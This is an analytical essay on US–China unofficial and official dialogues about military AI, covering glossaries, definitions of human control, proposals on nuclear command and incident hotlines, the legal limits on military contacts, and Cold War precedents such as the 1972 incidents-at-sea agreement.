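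Mixed teams of Americans and Chinese are good for finding shared fears but are a poor guide to how the two militaries would behave. In a real crisis, the American and Chinese staffs would work separately, with different information and orders, and would not trust each other. A game could test how they would behave only if the players knew how their own staffs work, and retired officers are the participants most likely to know. Public accounts describe how the organizers set up the games but not what the players decided, so outsiders cannot judge how realistic the play was.

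The glossaries are the most fully publicly documented part of the dialogue. By February 2023, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. Xiao said the teams took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. The teams wrote two glossaries, one for each country, with definitions that readers can compare, although China Daily called the result a shared glossary. Brookings explained that the teams did not want to settle for the lowest common denominator.

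Brookings (2024) published the American glossary that August and has extended it twice. The first extension resulted from the twelfth round. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides exchanged 20 terms about risk and that each defined nine of them. The American additions include "loss of control", "unintentional escalation" and "out of control AI-powered military crisis". An example of the last is a technical failure in a military system that sets off a chain reaction governments cannot quickly stop.

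The Chinese experts used the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, among other works, and the Americans used the Pentagon's dictionary and its directive on autonomous weapons. This let them bring in each military's own wording without an officer present, although a dictionary cannot show how a unit under attack applies a term.

### Two definitions of "meaningful human control"

Diplomats and campaigners often say that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons as they become more autonomous. Both teams defined the phrase, and the difference between their definitions could matter in combat.

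The Chinese experts defined control as a person confirming what the weapon is doing at critical points in a mission, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, so that the system never relies on sensors or software alone. The American experts listed three conditions for the quality of the decision. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful. And the weapon's design and the operators' training must make effective control possible.

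Suppose a warship's captain, who has trained on the ship's missile defense system and knows its limits, switches it to automatic mode because an attack is coming. The captain may well have meaningful control under the American definition, having made an informed and lawful decision to use a tested weapon, but seems to lack it under the Chinese definition, because nobody confirms each target before the system fires.

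Suppose an operator must approve every strike but has five seconds for each and sees only a colored box on a screen. This arrangement satisfies the Chinese wording, since a person confirms each step, but not the American wording, because the operator knows too little to judge whether a strike is lawful. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow who takes part in the dialogue, has acknowledged this danger, writing that the human role in many systems amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

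Two governments could therefore both promise "meaningful human control" and build quite different weapons. The difference is clear from the glossaries, but they cannot resolve it. The Chinese experts noted that the phrase is not an official military term in China, and the Pentagon's directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Americans wrote that official policy would override their definitions. Even a definition shared by both teams would have no force until the two militaries adopted it.

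### Proposals on nuclear command, cyberattacks and a hotline

In late 2025, participants published more specific ideas about limits on military AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, proposed a way to rank the events that might set off an AI-related crisis, so that the two governments could decide which to deal with first. Kahl, Sun and Xiao each wrote a response.

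Kahl's response shows what a former defense official can contribute. He proposed requiring a person to authorize any use of weapons when the two countries' forces meet in peacetime, such as when fighters intercept a patrol plane or one ship shadows another. He also suggested that each side notify the other of exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, and that both agree on how to check that a voice or text message on a crisis channel is genuine. Both would also pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. These ideas address situations that American and Chinese crews already face. But Kahl warned that compliance would be difficult to check because an observer can hardly tell whether a drone runs AI software.

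In September 2026, Sisson returned to the subject of nuclear command with Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who had also taken part in the dialogue. Brookings published their proposals as *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before an expected meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) is the fullest news account.

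Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the strike. Jiang proposed red lines barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare networks.

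Sisson's rule is weaker than the pledge Kahl had suggested, which would forbid any use of AI to interfere with nuclear command. Under Sisson's rule, a government could still use AI in such an attack if a person gave the order. The narrower rule may be easier for militaries to accept, and it would prevent a war that no one intended to start. It would not prevent a deliberate attack, which could also convince the other side that a nuclear strike was coming.

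Jiang also asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy. The definitions the teams published in 2024 allow different levels, so Jiang was in effect asking the governments to finish the experts' work of defining the term.

Jiang's third proposal was a military hotline for incidents involving AI. One country's defensive AI might detect suspicious activity on a network and respond automatically, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate, perhaps also automatically. A hotline would let the first government explain that the response was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating, before the second government treated the response as deliberate.

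The hotline might go unanswered. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, has argued that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over long before then. The hotline would be useful only if the officers on duty already had permission to speak, and on the Chinese side only the leaders of the PLA and the Communist Party could give that permission.

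By mid-September 2026, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. It is also unclear who should receive them. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI as well as nuclear weapons. The White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, among others, share responsibility in Washington.

### The Thailand meeting

The experts who met in Thailand in May 2024 belonged to a different series of talks with a similar mix of people. Jack Shanahan joined around 2020, right after retiring as head of the Pentagon's AI center. Allen, by contrast, had commanded a war before the current wave of AI.

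When Shanahan joined, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The code was probably the one that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation organization, drafted after a two-year consultation. The consultation included former military and intelligence officials and people with experience in weapons design. The organizers wanted them to set aside their countries' public positions and look for limits on AI-enabled weapons before they became too common to restrict.

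Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been talking past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their ideas in writing. The CISS glossary helps explain why. It quotes a Chinese government paper that calls such weapons "unacceptable" if they have five features, one of which is that nobody can stop them after launch. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but can be switched off therefore meets the Pentagon's definition, while the Chinese government could regard it as acceptable.

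When the group turned to testing, a discussion of acceptable error rates became heated after a Chinese participant suggested that a system might need to be only 75 percent safe and dismissed the consequence as one dead American. A former senior US official who was there thought this might have been a joke. Only the militaries could say what error rate they would accept in practice.

The group made more progress on accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine one of its weapons after a fatal failure, so the group tried to write standards that would give a rival some reason to believe the owner had found the cause and would not use the weapon again without fixing it first.

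The Thailand talks appear to have led to *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that also summarized it that December. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 practices after nearly two years of work. They recommended testing AI systems in conditions as close as possible to real operations, including against an enemy who tries to deceive them. They also recommended identifying potentially catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command and control, and asked governments to consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. Someone who has managed military programs can judge whether a testing office could follow this advice. The practices remain voluntary, and governments don't have to report whether they follow them.

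One participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023 if unofficial talks had not prepared officials for the subject. The participant had an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because officials seldom bring their leaders a subject they do not understand. Edelman, drawing on experience in government, said on a Brookings podcast in 2026 that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders to do that work.

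### What retired officers add and cannot supply

IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue differ in most respects, but they share a few people and backers. Fu Ying helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and signed an IDAIS statement, and the Berggruen Institute has supported both.

| | IDAIS | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Five meetings from October 2023 to April 2026 | 14 rounds from October 2019 to June 2026 |
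| People | Mostly scientists, with some company staff and civilian officials; no signatory listed with a military or intelligence post | Scholars, former defense officials and retired officers; some staff of military universities; a few unnamed Chinese members |
| Subjects | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and misuse by non-state actors | AI-enabled weapons, escalation and nuclear command; more recently also loss of control and biological risks |
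| Outputs | Joint statements with a common text | Parallel glossaries, essays under individual names, and games whose results are not public |
| Addressees | Mainly AI developers and civilian authorities | The two governments, including their armed forces |

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have moved toward the scientists' subjects. Xiao and colleagues report that recent unofficial talks have covered loss of control and the use of AI in biology. IDAIS, by contrast, has not taken up military uses. A group with some defense experience can bring in computer scientists when it needs them. Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security, for instance, spoke in Bali. Scientists who want to discuss targeting or nuclear warning would have to find people who have done that work.

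Retired officers and former defense officials supply some of that experience. They know where forces meet, how orders are passed down, which proposals a military staff would reject at once, and whom to call in their old departments. Kahl's suggestions on intercepts and shadowing draw on this kind of knowledge, as does the Thailand group's work on investigating accidents. But Kahl is a civilian and Sisson and Jiang are scholars, so expertise on military AI does not require military service.

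Retired officers' knowledge also goes out of date. Shanahan left the Pentagon in 2020, before large language models came into wide use, and by 2026 he could describe the Pentagon's testing habits better than its current systems. The problem is worse for learning about China, because the PLA has published much less about its policies than the Pentagon has. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, said that the United States knew very little about how thoroughly the Chinese military tests its AI or what procedures it has for preventing accidents. Two retired senior colonels from a military university could explain Chinese doctrine, but they may never have seen a current test report, and secrecy rules would probably stop them from sharing one.

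At the public event in January 2025, a journalist from Breaking Defense asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI were similar and different. At first nobody answered. Schneider then said that no one on the panel, or in the dialogue, could speak directly for either side's military. After 11 rounds, the participants understood one another's definitions and fears, but only the two armed forces could fully answer this basic question.

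Some participants favor keeping this division of labor for now. Sun argued in 2026 that on military matters the two governments should build on the principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks. Think tanks, scholars and retired officers could meanwhile keep discussing risk and decisions in a crisis. This maintains some contact while official relations are poor. It may also make it easier for serving officers to stay away, since each government can point to a dialogue on military AI without disclosing or promising anything about its own forces.

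## The case for bringing serving officials in, and what keeps them out

Those who want serving officers and defense officials in the talks care more about reaching agreements than about conversation. They start from the fact that retired officers can explain military thinking but cannot promise that an army will change. Scholars from two countries can learn a good deal from each other without serving officers present, but a rule on how armed forces use AI has to reach the people in those forces who use it.

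### Four conditions for governing a military use

An agreement can govern a given use of AI only if it meets four conditions:

1. Its terms cover the use.
2. The people who make it can commit the organization that uses the AI.
3. They know enough about the use to write a rule that people can follow.
4. Someone can check whether each side complies.

The case for including serving officials is that an agreement made without them will probably fail at least one of these tests, though the case is stronger for some tests than for others.

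Terms written by civilians may cover only civilian matters. For example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either government could use the official US–China channel for AI incidents to report a serious incident involving its "super intelligence" models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a naval drone fires on the wrong ship because its target-recognition software failed, the navy may not consider that software a "super intelligence" model. A defense official helping to draft the terms would have had good reason to ask whether they covered such a case.

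But serving officials are least needed for deciding what an agreement covers, and broad wording does not require them. The scientists and public figures who signed the open letter of September 2025 named military uses explicitly. Officers might even narrow an agreement's coverage by asking for exceptions to protect their programs.

Inviting serving officers to unofficial talks would not help secure military commitments, because officers cannot commit anyone there. Professors cannot bind an army either, but a head of state can, whether or not any officer has joined the talks. The American president is commander in chief, and Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Biden and Xi therefore had all the authority they needed when they agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

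The objection is correct that leaders hold the authority, but staff officers have to turn their orders into procedures, training, and requirements for the companies that build the systems. The officers decide, for instance, which of the competing meanings of "human control" to apply. A president could settle such questions personally but is unlikely to. If the officers had no part in the agreement, they may interpret it as requiring no change.

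The best reason to involve serving officials is their knowledge. A rule for a missile crew has to fit the time the crew has, the information on its screens and the orders it already follows. The usual reply is that governments consult their own militaries before they negotiate, so a civilian delegation can bring military advice with it. This works well for proposals that a government has prepared, but less well when the other side proposes something unexpected and someone has to judge on the spot whether a crew could do it. It also leaves each side to guess how the other's crews operate.

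Serving officers can help choose rules whose violation is visible. Sailors can see whether an armed drone has come within a mile of their ship, but not whether its software waited for a person's approval, which is the kind of difficulty Colin Kahl raised about drone swarms. Someone who has stood watch on a ship is more likely to propose the rule about distance. Skeptics have a good argument that bringing officers in would do little to help check compliance. No officer is going to let a rival inspect the software in a weapon, and intelligence agencies already watch foreign forces with satellites and intercepts without attending any dialogue.

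### Who argues for wider participation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, made an early version of the case in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their many suggestions for lowering the risk of accidental war included direct talks between militaries and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on a 1972 naval agreement. Horowitz later ran a Pentagon office responsible for emerging technology policy.

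Gregory Allen, who worked on strategy at the Pentagon's AI center before writing the CSIS analysis of AI diplomacy, reported that the Pentagon had asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI and that the PLA had declined. If he is right, officials are absent at least partly because the PLA refused to talk, and better invitations from the organizers of scientific meetings would not change that.

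Some Chinese experts also want the militaries involved. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a hotline between the US and Chinese militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the emphasis on military-to-military dialogue at the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, saying it could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone. Wang's comments, quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), were about relations in general, not AI talks specifically.

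Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, instead argued for more scientists and company experts, because most participants in recent Track II talks on AI had been "foreign policy and military professionals". They feared that this mix would keep attention on geopolitics and away from technical problems that researchers could solve together. Sun has seen such meetings firsthand as a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

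Their description seems to contradict the claim that military people are missing. But "military professionals" probably includes retired officers, professors at military universities and civilian defense analysts, who are common in security dialogues. A dialogue can include many such people and still have no one with the authority to direct a testing office.

Few people argue publicly for including intelligence officers in these dialogues, although intelligence services clearly follow AI. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran, AsiaOne reported. He was writing in a government outlet, so he did not have to answer questions from Americans.

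### What American law allows

In 1999 Congress restricted military contacts with China, a few months after a House committee had accused Beijing of stealing American nuclear weapons secrets. Section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2000 bars the secretary of defense from authorizing an exchange between the U.S. armed forces and the People's Liberation Army if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, military space operations, access to Defense Department laboratories and the release of restricted information. A catch-all for other advanced capabilities leaves little room to argue that a subject falls outside the list. The section exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian work.

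Congress did not mention AI, but a conversation about military AI could easily touch on the subjects it listed. Explaining how software helps detect a missile launch involves nuclear operations, and explaining how it sorts satellite images involves surveillance and reconnaissance. Error rates in a weapon's targeting system would probably count as an advanced capability.

Still, section 1201 forbids only contacts that would expose something harmful, and the secretary decides which ones would. Serving PLA officers attended the 2012 nuclear talks in Hawaii under the same law. A meeting on how drones should behave near ships could presumably pass the same test if the Americans described the behavior they wanted without revealing how their software produces it. The law's greater effect may be to make officials cautious, because they can break it by approving the wrong meeting but not by turning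 one down.

The section also applies only to contacts between the U.S. armed forces and the PLA. It does not stop a White House official from discussing military AI with a Chinese diplomat, or a retired American general from doing so with a retired Chinese colonel. Civilians and retirees are therefore easier to send than serving officers.

### Secrecy, permission and broken contact

Personal security rules also make it harder for officials to attend. Since 2017, a directive from the US director of national intelligence has required people with security clearances to report unofficial foreign travel and close, continuing ties to foreign nationals. They normally need approval before they travel. An officer who wants to attend a Track 1.5 meeting privately has to explain the trip to a security office. Long acquaintance with foreign participants, which made the Hawaii talks more candid, could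 cause the officer problems at the next background check.

Chinese rules are at least as strict. Under China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, people whose posts give them access to secrets need permission to go abroad, and restrictions continue for a time after they leave the job. The revised law also protects "work secrets", information that is not formally a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. A Chinese engineer at a military laboratory might struggle to know in advance what is safe to say about a failed test.

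The PLA also controls who speaks to foreigners on its behalf. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, who led the Chinese side at the military talks in Washington in November 2026, is a deputy director in the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation, Newsroom America reported. Officers there manage relations with foreign armed forces and know what the PLA is willing to discuss, but they do not run warning systems or test weapons. An American delegation that asks for serving Chinese officers may well get them without meeting anyone who works with AI.

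Both governments have also cut off military contacts to show displeasure. Washington suspended them after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and restricted them after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001. Beijing broke them off after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled calls between theater commanders, policy talks between the defense ministries and meetings on safety at sea. Most of this contact resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

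The unofficial AI talks continued during that break. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams, for example, were working on their glossaries. If serving officers had been essential to that work, Beijing could have stopped it too. But Beijing also suspended talks on climate change and drug trafficking in August 2022, so limiting a dialogue to civilians does not guarantee that it will continue.

### The risk of disclosing capabilities by accident

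Even officers who have permission to speak may reveal more than they should. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, examined this danger for unofficial US–China talks on advanced AI, and expected most of their analysis to also apply to Track 1.5. They noted that a participant might share sensitive information on purpose, believing that openness would build trust, or give it away while discussing something else. For example, it is hard to talk about which research a country funds without hinting at what it can already do.

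They described three ways disclosure could do harm. A rival that learns of a country's strength in AI-enabled cyber defense could invest in better attacks or plan to compete without cyber operations. A rival that learns of a weakness, such as unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, would know what to target. And a rival that becomes more certain of the other side's capabilities may act more boldly, because doubt about them is a reason for restraint.

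It is less clear whether disclosure would also speed up an AI race. Guest and Williams compared two mathematical models of competing developers. In the older model, sharing more information about capabilities makes a catastrophe more likely. In the newer one, it does so only when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of developing the technology first. Both models rest on strong assumptions, including that each developer acts as a single rational agent. Guest and Williams concluded that ordinary national security concerns were the stronger reason for caution.

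Talks about safety could also help a rival build better systems. Some methods make an AI model safer by making it easier to steer, which also makes it more useful to a military. Guest and Williams therefore suggested topics that participants could usefully discuss without revealing much: how developers test models before release, which red lines to set, how accidents might happen, and technical work such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally.

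Most of these topics resemble the agenda of the scientists at IDAIS. Serving officers would add comparatively little to a discussion of how companies should assess models. They would add most on how a particular force uses AI, but a careless answer there would do the most harm, and this knowledge is often what their governments most want to protect. For example, if an officer explains that a ship's defenses leave an operator four seconds to intervene, participants can draft a realistic rule, but a rival also learns how fast an attack needs to be.

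Governments sometimes disclose capabilities deliberately, and Guest and Williams note that such disclosures have steadied relations between rivals. Official talks suit these disclosures better than academic seminars that military officers attend, because in official talks a government can decide beforehand what its delegates will reveal and what it expects in return.

### What naval officers agreed in 1972

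Separate talks between militaries are the main alternative to including officers in AI safety dialogues. The best-known precedent is the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed guns and missile launchers at each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks the next year, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

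The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Naval officers did most of the negotiating, although the American team included civilians. Its head, John Warner, was under secretary of the navy when the talks began. An admiral led the Soviet side. Warner and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement on May 25, 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow.

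The agreement governs how crews behave. Ships that follow the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and may not shine searchlights onto their bridges. Pilots must take great care when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. Each government gives several days' notice of exercises that would endanger navigation. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and meet every year to review them.

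Professional knowledge influenced the most contested point, which was whether to set fixed minimum distances between ships. The Soviet negotiators wanted them, the Americans resisted, and the final text leaves the safe distance to the captain's judgment. Ships maneuver at different speeds in different weather, so a captain could stay outside a fixed limit and still cause a collision, even though such a limit looks easier to enforce.

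The agreement meets all four conditions unusually well. It specifies the dangerous acts, and the commanders who approved it could order their fleets to comply. The people who drafted it understood how ships move. Neither side needed inspectors, because the crew affected by a violation could see and photograph it. The annual reviews, which continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, also let both navies raise complaints without involving their foreign ministries.

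The 1972 naval agreement had limits too. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea, because Moscow rejected Washington's claim that the American ships had a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. Naval procedures could not settle a dispute that the two governments wanted to have. The officers also could not have signed the agreement without political leaders who wanted one.

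The comparison with AI is weakest on verification. A captain can see another ship turn, but nobody outside an autonomous vessel can tell whether a person or a program ordered the turn. An AI version would probably have to regulate machines' visible behavior, such as how close a drone may fly to a crewed aircraft, and not their software. It would suit drones and ships much better than cyber operations or intelligence analysis, where the two sides seldom see each other act.

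### The channels between the US military and the PLA

The United States and China already have military agreements. The first, in January 1998, set up regular talks on safety at sea but contained no rules for ships or aircraft. It did not prevent the 2001 collision, in which the Chinese pilot died. In 2014 and 2015, the two defense ministries added rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but these are not legally binding. Including officers in talks evidently does not guarantee a useful rule, especially when the two governments disagree about whether the American planes and ships should be there at all.

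The crisis communications working group is the most relevant existing channel. It met on November 2–3, 2026, for what the Chinese defense ministry counted as the fourth time (Global Times, 2026). Ministry spokesperson Chen Xi said the two sides discussed how to carry out what their presidents had agreed, strengthen communication, and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. According to the American summary, they also discussed additional channels for managing crises, but neither account mentions AI.

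The Pentagon calls the meetings annual, but it announced the first in October 2020. If the Chinese count starts with that one, the two militaries had held four meetings in about six years. ABC News reported that the two governments also agreed at their September summit to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Neither account of the November meeting says they signed it there.

This group could take up AI without inviting any officer to a scientific dialogue. It could begin with a short list of accidents that each side would want to hear about, such as a drone losing contact with its operator near the other's ships. The delegates have some authority over military communication, and officials could clear their statements beforehand to reduce the risk of accidental disclosure. But the delegates would need technical advice, since neither delegation's leader works on AI. Beijing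 could also suspend the group, as it suspended earlier military talks.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins has reasons to doubt hotlines besides the unanswered calls of 2023. In a January 2026 article, AsiaOne reported that she blamed the rigid hierarchy on the Chinese side, which discourages junior officers from taking initiative with Americans. An officer who answers before the leadership has chosen a position risks saying the wrong thing, so it is safer not to answer.

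Freeman's argument is weaker for a working group that meets when nothing is wrong. Such a group could agree in advance on a few messages that a duty officer may send without asking permission, such as that a system malfunctioned, that nobody ordered its action and that an investigation has begun. This would reduce the officer's risk, but only if the Central Military Commission approved the messages first, and nothing suggests that it has considered this.

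### Who has staffed the official AI talks

The American and Chinese governments have mostly kept military officials out of their talks on AI. The first talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. American officials had said beforehand that China's economic planning agency would also take part. According to Xu and Sun, the agenda covered risks, domestic rules and the safety of advanced systems.

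When official talks resumed in 2026, economic officials took over, even though the subject was national security. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of China's trade talks, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said that He and Bessent, as the leaders of the two sides, held the AI discussion themselves (华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*).

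This choice made practical sense because Bessent and He had a working relationship and a regular schedule of meetings, and both could speak for their leaders. But AI now shares a channel with tariffs and rare earths, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

| Meeting | Leaders named in public accounts | Defense officials named | AI discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | None | Yes |
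| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and trade representative Greer; He Lifeng | None | Yes |
| Washington, November 2–3, 2026 | Carras of the Department of War; Senior Colonel Wang | Both | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi | None | Yes |

After the September summit, the White House announced that the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November. The Chinese summary, as Lonergan quotes it, said that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification, and suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. By that standard, the dialogue and the channel do not need to meet the fourth condition, but they would still have to reach the people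 who would cause or notice a military incident.

It is unclear whether the November exchange happened. On November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date. The account from China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says that Xi called for more communication on the security risks of AI, but it mentions no session of the dialogue. The next day, Bessent told an interviewer that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a session either.

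The two presidents therefore discussed AI before the deadline, but neither account confirms that their officials held the promised exchange. Without a published delegation list, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether any exchange included defense officials.

Officials also have not said publicly who would answer an alert on the incident channel or what the recipient should do next, EconoTimes reported. If the channel connects the Treasury and the Chinese vice-premier's office, a warning about a malfunctioning weapon would have to pass from a military unit to an economic official, then to the other capital, and then to the forces that might be about to return fire.

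## The case for keeping the talks civilian

The case for civilian talks is that people outside government can do things officials cannot. They can speak freely because their governments can disown them, work on dangers that involve no military secrets, and keep meeting when the two countries' militaries have stopped. American and Soviet scientists relied on the same advantages during the Cold War, and enough is known about what they achieved to judge the argument.

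### Candor, deniability and shared dangers

Beijing may treat it as an offer if an American official says Washington might accept a limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks, but both governments can ignore the same remark from a professor. R. David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue told Brookings that some official bodies work in a similar way. He spent years with a UN group of experts on cybersecurity that tried to anticipate policy, and governments could then adopt its ideas or reject them. In the same conversation, Ryan Hass called the Biden administration's one round of official AI talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. Scholars who have met for years can find out what each side expects before officials meet.

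Shortly before those official talks, Xiao and Zhu (2024) argued in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that consensus on the social governance of AI "may be more feasible than in the sensitive domain of military security", given how little the two countries trust each other and how easily AI moves between civilian and military use. Sun Chenghao, writing in 2026 in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, also advised against rushing into substantive military dialogue, because neither country would soon be open about its strategic weapons and promises about them would be hard to verify. Sun preferred to start with loss of control, AI-assisted biological threats, terrorist misuse and deepfakes, where the two countries could see each other as "co-risk bearers".

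Suppose a terrorist group asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more contagious. Neither government gains if the chatbot answers, and a Chinese laboratory can explain how it detects such questions without mentioning the PLA. Civilian and military concerns are harder to separate for cyberattacks, because a test that shows whether a model can break into a power grid is useful both to the people who defend the grid and to a military unit that plans to attack one.

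In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that the two countries worry about the same things. They compared 44 government and company documents from 2024 and earlier, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of AI risk except privacy. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. The researchers graded the overlap by their own judgment, and one of the main American documents, President Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Regulations and company papers are still a reasonable guide to civilian concerns, but they provide little evidence of what either army would accept.

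None of these Chinese scholars wants to drop military subjects altogether. Xiao and Zhu thought unofficial talks on military AI remained necessary because official talks would probably avoid the subject. Sun wanted experts to break nuclear decisions into steps and identify the risk AI poses at each.

Xiao and Zhu report that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept up two rounds a year even at the lowest point in relations. But the organizers invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so the dialogue was never wholly separate from the state. Politics can also disrupt civilian contacts. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) lists the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and disputes over human rights among the factors that could hinder cooperation between Soviet and American scientists.

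### Two expert conferences in Geneva in 1958

In 1958 President Eisenhower refused to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests until experts had agreed on how to detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but gave way in May. Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva that July and August.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the Americans would need no political guidance, but the choice of delegates was political. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes the three leading Americans as an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, James Fisk. Many of the scientists at the conference worked for the state, some of them on weapons. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) shows that the Western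 experts also included Harold Brown of the Livermore weapons laboratory, Richard Latter of RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, and Doyle Northrup of the Defense Department. A senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, sat with the Soviet scientists.

Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because their only sign was a seismic wave much like an earthquake's. The experts had data from only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring stations. Brown and Latter calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90 percent of explosions as small as one kiloton. William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's bomb, then presented a system of about 170 land stations and several ships, which would identify small explosions less reliably. The experts agreed on 170 to 180 stations, and diplomats used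 that figure for the next three years.

Fisk had asked Washington whether Penney's system carried an acceptable risk and received no clear answer. The scientists therefore decided for themselves how much undetected cheating a treaty could tolerate, which is a political question.

The weapons scientists did not reveal how well their own countries' detection networks worked. Jacobson and Stein presume that neither side accepted a conclusion that its secret information contradicted. If so, the weapons scientists were useful even when they said nothing about their work, because they could reject a wrong number without explaining how they knew. Participants could still let secrets slip. Yevgeny Fedorov, the chief Soviet scientist, announced that his country had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific, when the United States had disclosed only 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but two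 had failed, so the Western scientists concluded that the Soviet figure must have come from something other than detection, possibly intercepted radio messages.

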